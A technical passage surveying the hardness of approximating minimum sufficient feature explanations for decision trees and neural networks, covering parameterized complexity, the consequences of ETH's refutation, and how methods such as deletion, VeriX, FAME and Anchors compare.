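When every choice fails for at least half of the sets, an explanation does slightly worse. If it leaves all the selectors free, too many of the small trees reach only 5/8, which lowers the total by at least 1/128. If it fixes a selector, the loss is at least of order 1/√(ln m), because one selector among many has little influence on the majority.

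With 1,024 sets, L has 11 selectors, and exactly 1,024 of their patterns contain more ones than zeros. Holding one selector fixed raises the probability that ones are in the majority from 0.5 to 0.623. The output is then 1 with probability at most 1 − 0.623/4 ≈ 0.844, compared with 0.875 in the good case.

### Repetition and padding

To widen this small gap, Kozachinskiy runs K independent copies of L, each with its own features. The combined tree T outputs 1 if the share of successful runs is at least 7/8 − g/2, where g is the gap for a single run. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of copies needed to push the probability above 1 − κ in one case and below κ in the other:

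K = 2 ln(2/κ) / g²

For 1,024 sets and κ = 0.05, this is about 7,800 copies. The padding construction then makes the only fallback explanation very large, as it does for circuits. In a tree, the construction attaches a chain of tests to each leaf with output 0, and the chain outputs 1 only if all the padding features are 1.

A circuit can place copies of L side by side, so its size grows only in proportion to the number of copies. A tree has to attach a new copy of L to every leaf of the previous one, so the numbers of leaves multiply. L has depth proportional to log m, and the number of copies, K, also grows in proportion to log m because g² shrinks like 1/ln m. The depth of T is therefore of order (log m)², and its size is quasi-polynomial. A fast algorithm for distinguishing the two cases would solve satisfiability in quasi-polynomial time, but not necessarily in polynomial time.

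The trees in the proof are far larger than any that people train. For 1,024 sets, the 7,800 runs read 11 selectors each, so T has more than 2^85,000 leaves.

### Is the assumption still safe?

In October 2026, an OpenAI model found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT (satisfiability with three variables per clause), which refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) steps for n variables, according to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. This is far from quasi-polynomial. Ignoring constants, the exponent for a million variables is about 970,000, compared with about 400 for a running time of 2^((log n)²). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory. Kozachinskiy's assumption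 is therefore unaffected.

Changing the selectors, but not the majority rule, makes the assumption unnecessary. The tree becomes too large only because holding one selector adds so little to the size of an explanation. We can instead use a constant multiple of log m selectors and compute the number of the chosen set from XORs of them, rather than reading it directly from the pattern. An error-correcting code gives XORs that leave every number equally likely when less than a certain fixed share of the selectors is held.

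If an explanation contains fewer than half that share, it cannot control which set is chosen, so a constant fraction of the choices are still sets that it does not hit exactly once. The code also ensures that, whichever set is chosen, any four of the free selectors behave like independent coin flips. Ones are therefore in the majority with probability at least 1/12, so the failures lower the probability of output 1 by a constant amount. If the explanation contains more selectors, ones are almost always in the majority, and the probability of output 1 drops to about 3/4.

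In both cases g stays above a fixed constant, so a fixed number of copies is enough for each κ. T then has polynomial size and depth proportional to log m, and the same gap for decision trees follows from P ≠ NP alone. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that the P versus NP question was still open in early December 2026 and that there are no good approaches to settling it.

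### From trees back to networks

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) points out that the hardness for trees carries over to neural networks by a standard translation. One hidden layer is again enough. For each leaf with output 1, we add a ReLU unit that computes the AND of the conditions on the path to that leaf. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the sum of these units is 1 if the tree outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has at most one hidden unit per leaf, and its explanations are the same as the tree's.

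The problem was already known to be this hard for networks in general. The result for trees shows that approximation is just as hard for a family of networks where we can quickly compute the exact probability for any given candidate set, instead of estimating it by sampling. According to Subercaseaux and colleagues, even if we knew that the minimum was k features, there is no obvious way to find them that is faster than trying every set of k.

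For linear models, by contrast, computing the probabilities exactly is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. But when the random values are uniform, the features have a natural order of usefulness, which Subercaseaux and colleagues use to find minimum sets in polynomial time if δ is allowed to shift slightly.

Combining trees makes the problem hard again under baseline sufficiency too. A random forest outputs the majority class of its trees. For a formula with L clauses, we can build one small tree per clause that outputs 1 if the clause is true or all the padding features are 1, and add L − 1 trees that always output 0. A majority of the 2L − 1 trees outputs 1 exactly when all L clause trees do, so the forest computes the padded formula. The minimum baseline-sufficient set is easy to find for each of these trees, but for the forest it is NP-hard to approximate within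 a factor of n^(1−ε).

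## When the explanation is small and running time may grow with its size

A person can follow an explanation with ten features but can hardly follow one with 5,000, so the most interesting decisions are those with a small minimum set. An algorithm that is fast whenever the minimum is small would be nearly as useful as one that is always fast. Most of the earlier constructions do not rule out such an algorithm, because even their small explanations grow with the size of the formula.

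Trying every small set of features is too slow. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten features among 1,000, and checking a billion of them per second would take about eight million years. The number of sets of k features among n grows roughly like n^k. The hope is to find an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n, with an exponent that does not depend on k.

### Fixed-parameter tractability

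An algorithm runs in fixed-parameter time, or FPT time, if it takes at most f(k) × N^c steps, where N is the length of the input, k is the parameter (for us, the size of the explanation), f is any computable function and c is a constant that does not depend on k. The function f may grow as fast as 2^k or faster. FPT also refers to the class of problems that such algorithms solve.

Some explanation problems belong to this class. One example is a hitting set network with one hidden layer in which every hidden unit reads only two features. An exactly sufficient set must contain at least one of each unit's two features. We pick a unit with neither feature in the explanation yet and try both ways of adding one. We stop after k additions, so there are at most 2^k combinations to try. For k = 10, that is 1,024 combinations, whether the network has 50 features or a million. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time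 Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* uses the same branching method for vertex covers in graphs to illustrate fixed-parameter algorithms.

If every unit reads at most three features, the number of combinations rises to 3^k, or 59,049 for k = 10. If a unit can read any number of features, each step may have up to n branches, so the total can again reach n^k.

### The classes W[1], W[2] and W[P]

Finding a minimum vertex cover is NP-hard, yet the branching method solves it in FPT time when the cover is small. NP-hardness alone therefore cannot show that a problem lies outside FPT. Parameterized complexity uses its own classes for this, and each has a standard hard problem:

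- W[1]: does a graph contain a clique of k vertices?
- W[2]: does a list of sets have a hitting set of k elements?
- W[P]: can we satisfy a circuit of AND and OR gates by setting at most k of its inputs to 1?

In general, a problem belongs to W[t] if it can be translated into satisfying a constant-depth circuit by setting exactly k of its inputs to 1, where no path through the circuit passes more than t gates with more than two inputs. W[P] drops the limits on depth and on the number of these gates. The translation may take FPT time, and the new parameter k must be bounded by a function of the old one.

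FPT is contained in W[1], which is contained in W[2], which is contained in W[P]. Researchers believe that FPT ≠ W[1], which means that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time f(k) × N^c. This assumption implies FPT ≠ W[2], which implies FPT ≠ W[P], which implies P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is therefore the safest of the four assumptions for a theorem to rely on, and FPT ≠ W[1] is the least safe.

### A ratio that depends only on k

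Marx's *Completely inapproximable monotone and antimonotone parameterized problems* defines approximation in FPT time. The algorithm receives an input and a number k. If a solution of size at most k exists, the algorithm must return one of size at most k × ρ(k), in FPT time. The ratio ρ may be any computable function of k but must not depend on the size of the input. For example, if ρ(k) = k and a decision has a ten-feature explanation, the algorithm with k = 10 would return one with at most 100 features, whether the picture has ten thousand pixels or ten million.

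The greedy algorithm for hitting sets doesn't meet this standard, because its logarithmic factor grows with the network. Chen and Lin (2015), in *The Constant Inapproximability of the Parameterized Dominating Set Problem*, point out that the usual bad examples for the greedy algorithm have solutions of constant size, so no function of the minimum size can bound the size of the set it returns.

Allowing FPT time is less of a concession than it seems. Marx explains that, if we can check candidate sets quickly, any fixed-parameter approximation algorithm yields a polynomial-time algorithm whose explanations are also bounded in size by some function of the minimum, though perhaps a worse one. We run the algorithm with ratio ρ for k = 1, 2, …, n, stop each run after N^(c+1) steps, and keep the smallest sufficient set found, or all n features if none is found. This takes polynomial time. Now let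 k be the true minimum. If f(k) is at most N, the run for this k finishes, because it takes at most f(k) × N^c steps, which is at most N^(c+1). If f(k) is larger than N, we can return all n features, because n is at most N and so less than f(k). In both cases, a function of k bounds the size of the result.

### General networks under exact sufficiency

Assuming only P ≠ NP, no fixed-parameter algorithm can guarantee any approximation ratio for neural networks in general when explanations must be exactly sufficient. For any r we choose, the XOR construction turns a formula into a network whose smallest explanation is a single feature w if the formula is unsatisfiable, and has at least r + 1 features if it is satisfiable.

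Suppose an FPT algorithm with ratio ρ always returned a sufficient set. The value ρ(1) is a constant, say 1,000, so we set r = 1,000. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the minimum is 1, and the algorithm returns at most 1,000 features within f(1) × N^c steps. If the formula is satisfiable, every sufficient set has at least 1,001 features. We therefore run the algorithm for f(1) × N^c steps and check whether it has returned at most 1,000 features. Because f(1) is a constant, this decides satisfiability in polynomial time.

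The argument uses only the values of ρ and f at 1, so it holds however fast the two functions grow. It also needs much smaller networks than the proof for the factor n^(1−ε). A formula with 20 variables gives 20,001 features here, compared with 160,001 for the factor n^0.75.

Marx's definition allows any output when no solution of size k exists. Under that rule, an algorithm could answer {w} for all these networks when k = 1 and never count as wrong. The result above therefore concerns algorithms that always return a sufficient set, and algorithms that only have to decide whether the minimum is at most k or more than k × ρ(k). Marx's own theorem also covers the deciding version.

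### One hidden layer: from constant factors to every ratio

In the XOR networks, even checking whether {w} is an explanation is hard. In hitting set networks with one hidden layer, only the search for a small explanation is hard, and the question is whether that search gets easier when the smallest explanation is small.

The dominating set problem is another form of the hitting set problem. A dominating set of a graph is a set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it. Downey and Fellows showed in the 1990s that the exact problem is W[2]-complete. In their 2013 textbook, they listed whether it can be approximated in FPT time among the "most infamous" open questions of the field.

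The usual tools for proving inapproximability can't settle this question. They rest on the PCP theorem, which turns a yes-or-no problem into one with a gap, and the resulting instances have large optimal solutions, typically a fixed power of n. Chen and Lin explain that this is unavoidable because, if the instances had very small solutions, trying all small sets would solve NP-hard problems far faster than anyone expects.

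Chen and Lin took their gap from a different source, a reduction by Lin from the clique problem that turns a graph into a bipartite one. If a sufficiently large graph with n vertices has a clique of five vertices, then some ten vertices on the left side of the bipartite graph have at least n common neighbours. If it has no such clique, no ten vertices have more than 720. Chen and Lin turned this difference into a gap for dominating sets and widened it with a specially designed graph product. They proved that no FPT algorithm approximates the minimum dominating set within any constant factor unless FPT = W[1].

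Karthik, Laekhanukit and Manurangsi (2017), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Approximating Dominating Set*, extended this from constants to every computable function of k, under the same assumption. They ruled out even the factor (log n)^(1/p(k)) for some polynomial p. For any fixed k, this factor grows with n and eventually exceeds ρ(k), whatever ρ is. Inputs where it does not yet exceed ρ(k) have size bounded by a function of k, so trying all sets solves them in FPT time.

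The same theorem holds for the smallest exactly sufficient set of a network with one hidden layer, by the hitting set encoding. Even if we know that some k features explain a decision, no algorithm can guarantee to find an explanation with at most ρ(k) features in a running time where the exponent of n is the same for every k.

### A short proof from cliques

*Almost Optimal FPT Inapproximability for k-SetCover* (Guruswami and Ren, September 2026) gives a much shorter proof with a better factor. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the proof. In terms of networks, it turns the question of whether a graph G has a clique of k vertices into a network with one feature for each edge of G. The input is all ones, as before.

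The construction uses colourings of the vertices. Let h be the size that every explanation should exceed when there is no clique. We choose a collection of colourings, each with 2h colours, such that for any 2h vertices, at least one colouring gives them all different colours. Such a collection is called a perfect hash family, and there are efficient ways to build one.

Next we list all "bad" graphs, which are the graphs on the 2h colours with at most h edges and no clique of size k. The network has one hidden unit for every colouring and every bad graph. Its inputs are the edges of G whose two ends have either the same colour or colours that are not joined in the bad graph. An explanation is sufficient if it contains at least one input of every unit.

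Suppose G has a clique of k vertices. We hold its k(k−1)/2 edges and consider any unit. If two vertices of the clique have the same colour, the unit reads the edge between them. Otherwise the clique has k different colours. The bad graph has no clique of size k, so two of these colours are not joined in it, and the unit reads the edge between the clique vertices with those two colours. Every unit therefore reads at least one held edge, so the k(k−1)/2 edges are sufficient.

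Suppose G has no such clique, and take any set of at most h edges. These edges touch at most 2h vertices, so some colouring gives all these vertices different colours. If we replace each vertex by its colour, the chosen edges form a graph on the colours with at most h edges. This graph has no clique of size k, because otherwise G would have one too, so it is on the list of bad graphs. Its unit reads none of the chosen edges, so the set is not sufficient.

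The smallest explanation therefore has size at most K = k(k−1)/2 in one case and more than h in the other. To rule out a given approximation ratio ρ, we set h = ρ(K) × K. Building the network then takes time equal to a function of k times a polynomial, which a parameterized reduction allows.

The number of hidden units grows very quickly. For k = 5, the small explanation has 10 edges. To exclude a ratio of 10 we need h = 100, and there are more than 10²⁷¹ bad graphs on 200 colours. Some growth is unavoidable, because the greedy algorithm's logarithmic factor stays small unless there are very many hidden units. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for networks of every size, but a modest approximation factor remains possible at the sizes people use.

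If the network must have polynomial size for every k, h can be as large as log n / log log n. For fixed k this almost matches the greedy algorithm. Lin and Zheng (2026), in *Near-Logarithmic Inapproximability of Parameterized Set Cover*, independently reached nearly the same bound, again assuming FPT ≠ W[1]. They mention that under the weaker assumption FPT ≠ W[2], researchers have so far excluded only constant factors. They also found an obstacle to excluding factors that grow with n. A proof would imply that the exact problem is W[2]-hard even when the number of hidden units grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, again allowing randomised reductions.

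### Marx's theorem on monotone circuits

Marx ruled out every approximation ratio for deeper networks in 2010, seven years before the result for one hidden layer. His theorem is about monotone circuits, which have only AND and OR gates. The task is to find the lightest satisfying assignment, the one that satisfies the circuit with the fewest ones.

At the all-ones input, this is the same as finding a minimum sufficient set. As with monotonic networks, a set is exactly sufficient if and only if the output stays 1 when all the other features are 0. Each sufficient set therefore corresponds to a satisfying assignment in which the features in the set are 1 and the rest are 0. For (a OR b) AND (b OR c), the satisfying assignment with the fewest 1s sets only b to 1, so {b} is the minimum sufficient set. Translating the circuit into a ReLU network doesn't change its explanations.

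Marx proved that no FPT algorithm approximates the lightest satisfying assignment of a monotone circuit within any computable ratio ρ, unless FPT = W[P]. Earlier work had excluded only a factor of 2 and then factors that are powers of a logarithm. (Marx's abstract says "unless FPT ≠ W[1]", with the sign reversed. It should say FPT = W[1].)

This proof uses colourings too. Suppose we want to know whether k ones are enough to satisfy a monotone circuit C, and let k′ be k × ρ(k), rounded up. We take a collection of colourings of the features, each with k′ colours, such that any k′ features all get different colours in at least one colouring. The new circuit C′ accepts a set S of features if, for every colouring in the collection, there are k colours such that the features of S with those colours alone satisfy C.

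- If k features satisfy C, they also satisfy C′. They have at most k different colours under any colouring, so we can choose those colours and keep the complete set.
- If no k features satisfy C, no k′ features satisfy C′. Under the colouring that gives them all different colours, any k colours select only k of the features, which are too few for C.

If the minimum for C is at most k, the minimum for C′ is also at most k. If the minimum for C is k + 1 or more, the minimum for C′ is larger than k′. An approximation algorithm for C′ could therefore decide whether k ones are enough for C, which is a W[P]-complete problem.

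A small example shows the step from k + 1 to k′ + 1. Let C have four features and output 1 if at least two of them are 1, so its minimum is 2. Take k = 1 and ρ(1) = 2, which gives two colours. Two colourings are enough to separate every pair of features. One splits the features into {1,2} and {3,4}, and the other into {1,3} and {2,4}. C′ accepts a set exactly when, under each colouring, at least two of its members are in the same group. No pair meets this condition, because at least one colouring separates it. Any three features do, because there are only two groups in each colouring. The minimum therefore rises from 2 to 3, whereas a minimum of 1 would have stayed at 1.

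If C′ outputs 0 even at the all-ones input, there is no decision to explain, and no k features satisfy C. Evaluating C′ once at that input is enough to check this.

As in the clique proof, the new circuit is much larger than C. For k = 10 and a ratio of 10, it contains about 1.9 × 10¹³ copies of C for every colouring.

### Two hidden layers and three

C′ puts one AND and one OR on top of C. A hitting set problem is an AND of ORs, so if C encodes one, C′ has four alternating levels. Finding hitting sets is W[2]-complete, so Marx's theorem holds for circuits of depth 4 unless FPT = W[2].

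A ReLU network with three hidden layers can compute such a circuit. Each hidden unit computes relu(1 − the sum of its inputs). The first layer detects which of the lowest ORs are false, the second detects which ANDs are true (those with no false OR), and the third detects which upper ORs are false (those with no true AND). The network outputs 1 if the third layer's outputs sum to less than 1/2.

Guruswami, Lin and colleagues (2026) strengthened the bound at depth 4 in *On the Approximability of Parameterized Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment*. They showed that, for every computable function α(k) that tends to 0, an FPT algorithm with factor n^α(k) would imply FPT = W[2]. For a fixed k, this factor is a fixed power of n, which eventually exceeds any power of log n. Their proof follows Marx's but uses more colours, so fewer colourings are enough, and it lets k′ grow with n.

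Depth 3, an AND of ORs of ANDs, is much closer to depth 2. Guruswami and colleagues give an FPT algorithm with an approximation factor of order 2^k log n. The algorithm ignores the lowest ANDs with more than k inputs, because k features cannot make them true. It then repeatedly picks the AND that makes the most new ORs true and adds all of its features. A minimum set of k features has 2^k subsets, so one of them must make at least 1/2^k of the remaining ORs true. After about 2^k ln n rounds, each adding at most k features, every OR is true.

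If the smallest explanation has three features and the circuit has a million ORs, this guarantees an explanation of at most 333 features. If the smallest has ten, the bound rises to about 141,000, so the guarantee soon becomes useless in practice. But it shows that the hardness found at depth 4 does not already hold at depth 3. Circuits of depth 3 correspond to monotone networks with two hidden layers, although not every network with two hidden layers has this form.

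### Baseline sufficiency without monotonicity

If a network may penalise large explanations, a single hidden layer is enough for a far wider gap. The padding construction shows this for baseline sufficiency. We take a hitting set problem with t elements and L sets, a feature for each element, and m padding features. The input is all ones and the reference is all zeros. The hidden layer has one unit for each set, which is 1 if the explanation misses the set, one unit for the AND of the padding features, and one further unit

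relu(u₁ + … + u_t − k),

which is positive when the explanation holds more than k elements. The network outputs 1 if

(number of missed sets) + (excess over k) − (L + t) × (padding unit) < 1/2.

If a hitting set of k elements exists, the k corresponding features are a sufficient set. If none exists, an explanation must contain all m padding features, because any hitting set is too large and triggers the extra unit. By the same calculation as in the baseline section, if m is at least t and at least (2k)^(1/ε), an algorithm with factor n^(1−ε) would separate the two cases. So no FPT-time algorithm approximates the minimum baseline-sufficient set within n^(1−ε) unless FPT = W[2].

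Marx considers this type of hardness result less enlightening because it depends on problems where a larger set may stop being a solution. In such a problem, all solutions may have nearly the same size, in which case approximating the minimum amounts to finding it. But under baseline sufficiency, a larger set may also stop being an explanation, so the result applies to a definition that people use.

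The probabilistic construction does not carry over as easily. It needs about log₂(t/(1−δ)) copies of every variable, so the number of features needed to fix k variables grows with t. A parameterized reduction requires a bound on this number that depends only on k.

### From published theorems to networks

Most of these theorems are about graphs, lists of sets or circuits. The results for networks follow because the encodings leave the minimum size unchanged.

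| Networks | What FPT algorithms cannot achieve | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, exact sufficiency | any ratio ρ(k) | P ≠ NP | direct, from the XOR construction |
| Hitting set networks, one hidden layer | any computable ratio ρ(k) | FPT ≠ W[1] | Karthik and colleagues, for dominating sets |
| Monotone, three hidden layers | any computable ratio ρ(k) | FPT ≠ W[2] | Marx, for circuits of depth 4 |
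| Monotone, any depth | any computable ratio ρ(k) | FPT ≠ W[P] | Marx, for circuits |
| One hidden layer, baseline sufficiency | a factor of n^(1−ε) | FPT ≠ W[2] | direct, from the hardness of hitting set |

The encodings themselves are partly published, by Barceló and colleagues for circuits and in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* for hitting sets.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the related problem of finding a small circuit, a set of units and connections inside the network, rather than a small set of input features. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites their paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, in its own work on finding circuits with guarantees. Hardness results for circuits don't establish hardness for sets of input features unless a reduction connects the two problems.

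### What the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis changes

Several results in this area assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than any assumption in the table. ETH said that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. An OpenAI algorithm refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm for that refutation on 16 October without human input.

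Refuting ETH also refutes two stronger hypotheses. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) was the conjecture that the time for k-SAT approaches 2^n as the clauses get longer. Gap-ETH was the conjecture that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those where every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. An algorithm that decides satisfiability faster also makes this distinction faster.

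OpenAI's algorithm doesn't help solve actual formulas. Szeider calculates that it begins to differ from exhaustive search only at 2^(10^10) variables, or at 2^131071 variables and clauses in the version with the best running time. But ETH is false, so a theorem that assumes it no longer supports its conclusion.

Little is lost for the ratio ρ(k). In 2017, shortly before Karthik and colleagues, Chalermsook and co-authors ruled out every computable ratio for dominating sets, assuming Gap-ETH. Their proof can no longer rely on that assumption, but the theorem of Karthik and colleagues rules out the same ratios assuming FPT ≠ W[1]. That theorem also covers the factor slightly above a constant that Chen and Lin obtained using ETH.

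The larger loss is in the running times that can be ruled out. Under ETH, Karthik and colleagues had shown that no algorithm reaches a ratio ρ(k) in time T(k) × n^(o(k)), where o(k) is any exponent that grows more slowly than k. Under SETH, they had ruled out n^(k−ε). The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] rules out only exponents that stay fixed as k grows, so a running time of n^√k is no longer ruled out, though nobody knows an algorithm that achieves it. For 1,000 features and k = 10, that would take about 3 × 10⁹ steps, which a computer can manage.

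*Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis under ETH* (2023) is affected too. The hypothesis is a parameterized counterpart of the PCP theorem. It states that, for constraint problems with k variables and many possible values for each, no FPT algorithm can distinguish fully satisfiable instances from those where a fixed share of the constraints must fail. It may still be true, but it again lacks a proof from a standard assumption. Guruswami and Ren's proof for set cover does not use the hypothesis.

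Fortnow notes on the Computational Complexity blog that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false, and that other assumptions can replace it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a 1990 hypothesis that satisfiability for formulas of length L takes more than 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for every ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis, which restores many of the old bounds with slightly smaller exponents. For set cover, Lin and Zheng rule out running times of f(k) × n^(o(k)) under an assumption about finding k jointly orthogonal vectors.

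### Why FPT ≠ W[1] survives

ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so refuting ETH would remove one reason to believe the weaker assumption. The proof starts with a 3-SAT formula whose number of clauses is proportional to n, which standard preprocessing lets us assume. We divide the clauses into k groups. For each group, we create one vertex for every assignment to its variables that satisfies all its clauses. We join two vertices from different groups if their assignments agree on the variables they share. A clique of k vertices then gives an assignment that satisfies the whole formula.

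With k groups, the graph has about 2^(an/k) vertices, for some constant a. If an algorithm could find cliques in f(k) × N^c steps, it would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(acn/k) steps. Because c does not depend on k, choosing a large k would make the exponent as small a fraction of n as we like, and ETH would be false.

The reverse does not follow. For it to hold, a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would have to give an FPT algorithm for finding cliques, and the obvious translation produces a formula that is too large. In a graph with 1,024 vertices, ten bits describe a vertex, so 100 variables describe a list of ten vertices. But every missing edge requires a clause of 20 literals for each ordered pair of positions in the list. If half of the edges are missing, this makes about 24 million clauses, and splitting them into clauses of three literals adds about 400 million variables. The algorithm is only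 guaranteed to be faster than exhaustive search over all of these variables, not the original 100.

Molter explains that the refutation shows that M[1], a class between FPT and W[1], equals FPT, but leaves open whether W[1] is larger. The standard problem for M[1] is satisfiability for formulas with only k × log N variables, where N is the length of the padded input. Trying all assignments takes N^k steps. Once the formula exceeds a size that depends only on k, the new algorithms divide the exponent by k and take only about N steps, which puts the problem in FPT.

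In November 2026, Molter gave new proofs of running-time bounds that had relied on ETH, assuming FPT ≠ W[1] instead. Szeider has proposed a separate hypothesis about cliques in graphs whose vertices form a k-by-k grid, and Molter notes that it would imply FPT ≠ W[1].

*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) presents a faster algorithm for a related problem, finding cliques of size k in hypergraphs where each edge joins h vertices. The algorithm, which is almost entirely due to AI, takes about n^((1−ε)k) steps, for some ε > 0 that depends on h. This is a substantial speedup, but k is still in the exponent of n, so the algorithm does not run in FPT time.

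## What common explanation methods guarantee about size

Practical explanation methods differ in how they search and in what they guarantee about the feature sets they return. Some guarantee that a set is exactly sufficient and that removing any single feature would make it insufficient. None guarantees, for neural networks in general, that the set is close to the minimum size.

### Deleting features one at a time

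Deletion starts from the full set of n features, which is always sufficient. It frees one feature at a time, letting it take any value, and runs a verifier to check whether the remaining set is still exactly sufficient. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature goes back into the set; otherwise it stays free. Each feature is tried once, so the method takes n verifier calls. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* applies deletion to neural networks by translating each network into constraints for an optimisation solver, which serves as the verifier.

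The result is subset-minimal. If a feature was put back, the set at that moment was not sufficient without it. The final set is a subset of that earlier set, and exact sufficiency is monotone, so the final set isn't sufficient without that feature either.

A subset-minimal set can still be very large, as with the function x₁ OR (x₂ AND … AND xₙ) from the first section. The hub network computes this function on 784 features, as many as an MNIST digit has pixels. Its first feature is the hub h, and the others are p₁ to p₇₈₃. If deletion at the all-ones input tries h first, it can release h because all the pᵢ are still fixed, but it must then keep all 783 of them. If it tries any pᵢ first, it ends with {h}.

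The set of 783 features cannot be reduced, but it is neither small nor near the minimum. A set is small if it contains few of the input's features, cannot be reduced if none of its proper subsets is sufficient, and is near the minimum if no other sufficient set is much smaller. For an image with 784 pixels, a set of 20 is small, but it is 20 times the minimum size if one pixel is sufficient. But if every sufficient set has at least 700 features, even the full set of 784 is within a factor of 1.12 of the minimum.

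### What a better order can repair

In the hub network, deletion fails only if it starts with h, so a random order finds the minimum set with probability 783/784. In other networks, nearly all random orders fail. For example, a network with five hubs and 779 other features could output 1 when all five hubs are 1 or at least 78 of the other features are. The five hubs form the minimum set. Deletion returns them only if fewer than 78 of the other features are still in the set when it reaches the first hub, which happens for about one random order in 89,000. All other orders give a set of 78 features, so a few restarts would not help.

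Some deletion order always leads to a minimum explanation. If deletion first tries all the features outside a minimum set, it can release them all and must then keep the rest. But the hardness results also apply to finding such an order, so even with a perfect verifier, no polynomial-time rule for choosing the order can guarantee an explanation within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) of the minimum size for all networks unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, describe the practical side of this problem as a circular dependency, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation should reveal.

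The deletion order also affects what an explanation looks like. In the MNIST experiments of *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, deletion went through the pixels from top left to bottom right. It released the top of the image while the rest was still fixed, so the explanations ended up at the bottom. Starting with pixels far from the centre gave equally correct explanations nearer the middle.

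### VeriX and its successors

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, order the pixels by sensitivity. They change one pixel at a time, measure how far the network's confidence in its decision falls, and try the least sensitive pixels first. Free pixels may change by at most 5% of the brightness range for MNIST digits and 0.5% for traffic signs from the GTSRB data set.

On the digits, the sensitivity order gave explanations of 180.6 pixels on average, compared with 294.2 for a random order. The difference was smaller on the traffic signs, with 357.0 pixels compared with 383.5. The researchers also tried 100 random orders on each of the first ten digits in the test set, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller set. Computing an explanation took about three minutes for a digit and 14 minutes for a traffic sign.

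The improvement is real on these networks, but it comes with no guarantee. We can give the hub network the score

h + w × relu(p₁ + … + p₇₈₃ − 782)

and let it output 1 when the score is above 1/2. With w = 2, changing h to 0 lowers the score by 1, and changing any pᵢ lowers it by 2. VeriX would therefore try h first and return 783 features. With w = 3/4, h is the most sensitive feature, so VeriX would try it last and return {h}. Both networks make the same decision on every yes-or-no input.

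Wu and colleagues call their explanations "optimal", but they define this as subset-minimal and note that having the fewest possible features is a stronger requirement. Even subset-minimality depends on the verifier. When they used a faster verifier that sometimes cannot decide, deletion had to keep a feature after every undecided check, and the average explanation for a digit grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels. These larger sets are still sufficient but may include unnecessary features. Timeouts have the same effect, and the experiments stopped each check after 300 seconds.

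Later programs mainly make the search faster. VeriX+, the subject of *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), can test batches of features by binary search. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, this gives the same result as testing the features one by one in the same order, with fewer verifier calls. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) runs many of the checks on simplified versions of the network and proves that this gives the same explanation as plain deletion. Neither change brings the explanation closer to the minimum size.

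FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, releases features in batches. It computes linear bounds on how much each feature could push the network towards another class, releases a batch if the combined push cannot change the decision, then recomputes the bounds and repeats. Testing each feature alone would not justify releasing a batch. In the hub network, for example, we can release h or p₁, but not both. FAME's bounds cannot justify removing any more features from its final set, but an exact verifier might still remove some. The paper also measures a "distance to minimality", which is the distance to a nearby subset-minimal set, not to the minimum.

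### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for a rule, such as "the review contains the words *not* and *bad*", that keeps the decision the same for at least 95% of random variations of the input. This condition is probabilistic sufficiency with δ = 0.95, and the paper calls the share of variations that keep the decision the rule's precision. The method needs no verifier and no access to the inside of the network. Its guarantee is statistical, because it estimates precision by sampling and accepts a rule only when the samples give enough confidence that the true precision reaches the threshold.

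The search starts with an empty rule. In each round, it tries adding each remaining feature and estimates the precision of the resulting rules, using most of its samples on the leading candidates. It adds the best feature and stops as soon as the rule is precise enough. The full method keeps several rules at a time instead of one.

Among sufficiently precise rules, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer those with the greatest coverage, which is the probability that a random input fits the rule. If all features are independent fair coin flips, a rule with k features has coverage 2^(−k), so the rule with the greatest coverage is a minimum set. In this case, finding the ideal Anchors rule is exactly the problem that Wäldchen and colleagues proved hard to approximate. Ribeiro and colleagues also call this problem intractable. They expect their search to find short rules but don't prove that it does.

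Adding one feature at a time can fail when features help only in combination. Suppose a network outputs 1 when a = b or when c₁ to c₇₈₂ are all 1, the input is all ones, and the free features take random values. Holding a and b guarantees the decision. But holding a alone doesn't change the precision, because b still matches it only half of the time, while holding any cᵢ raises the precision very slightly. If the one-rule search knew the precisions exactly, it would add all 782 of the cᵢ and never choose a or b.

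Sampling cannot detect such small differences, so the first choices would in practice be close to random. Once the search picks a or b, the other is clearly the best next choice, so the search adds it and stops. By then it has added about 260 of the cᵢ on average. None of them are necessary, but the search never removes features.

An anchor can also be too small to be exactly sufficient. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva studied boosted trees, models that add up the scores of many decision trees, and checked each anchor against all possible inputs. On two of their five data sets, more than 99% of the anchors had a counterexample, and on two others more than 80% did.

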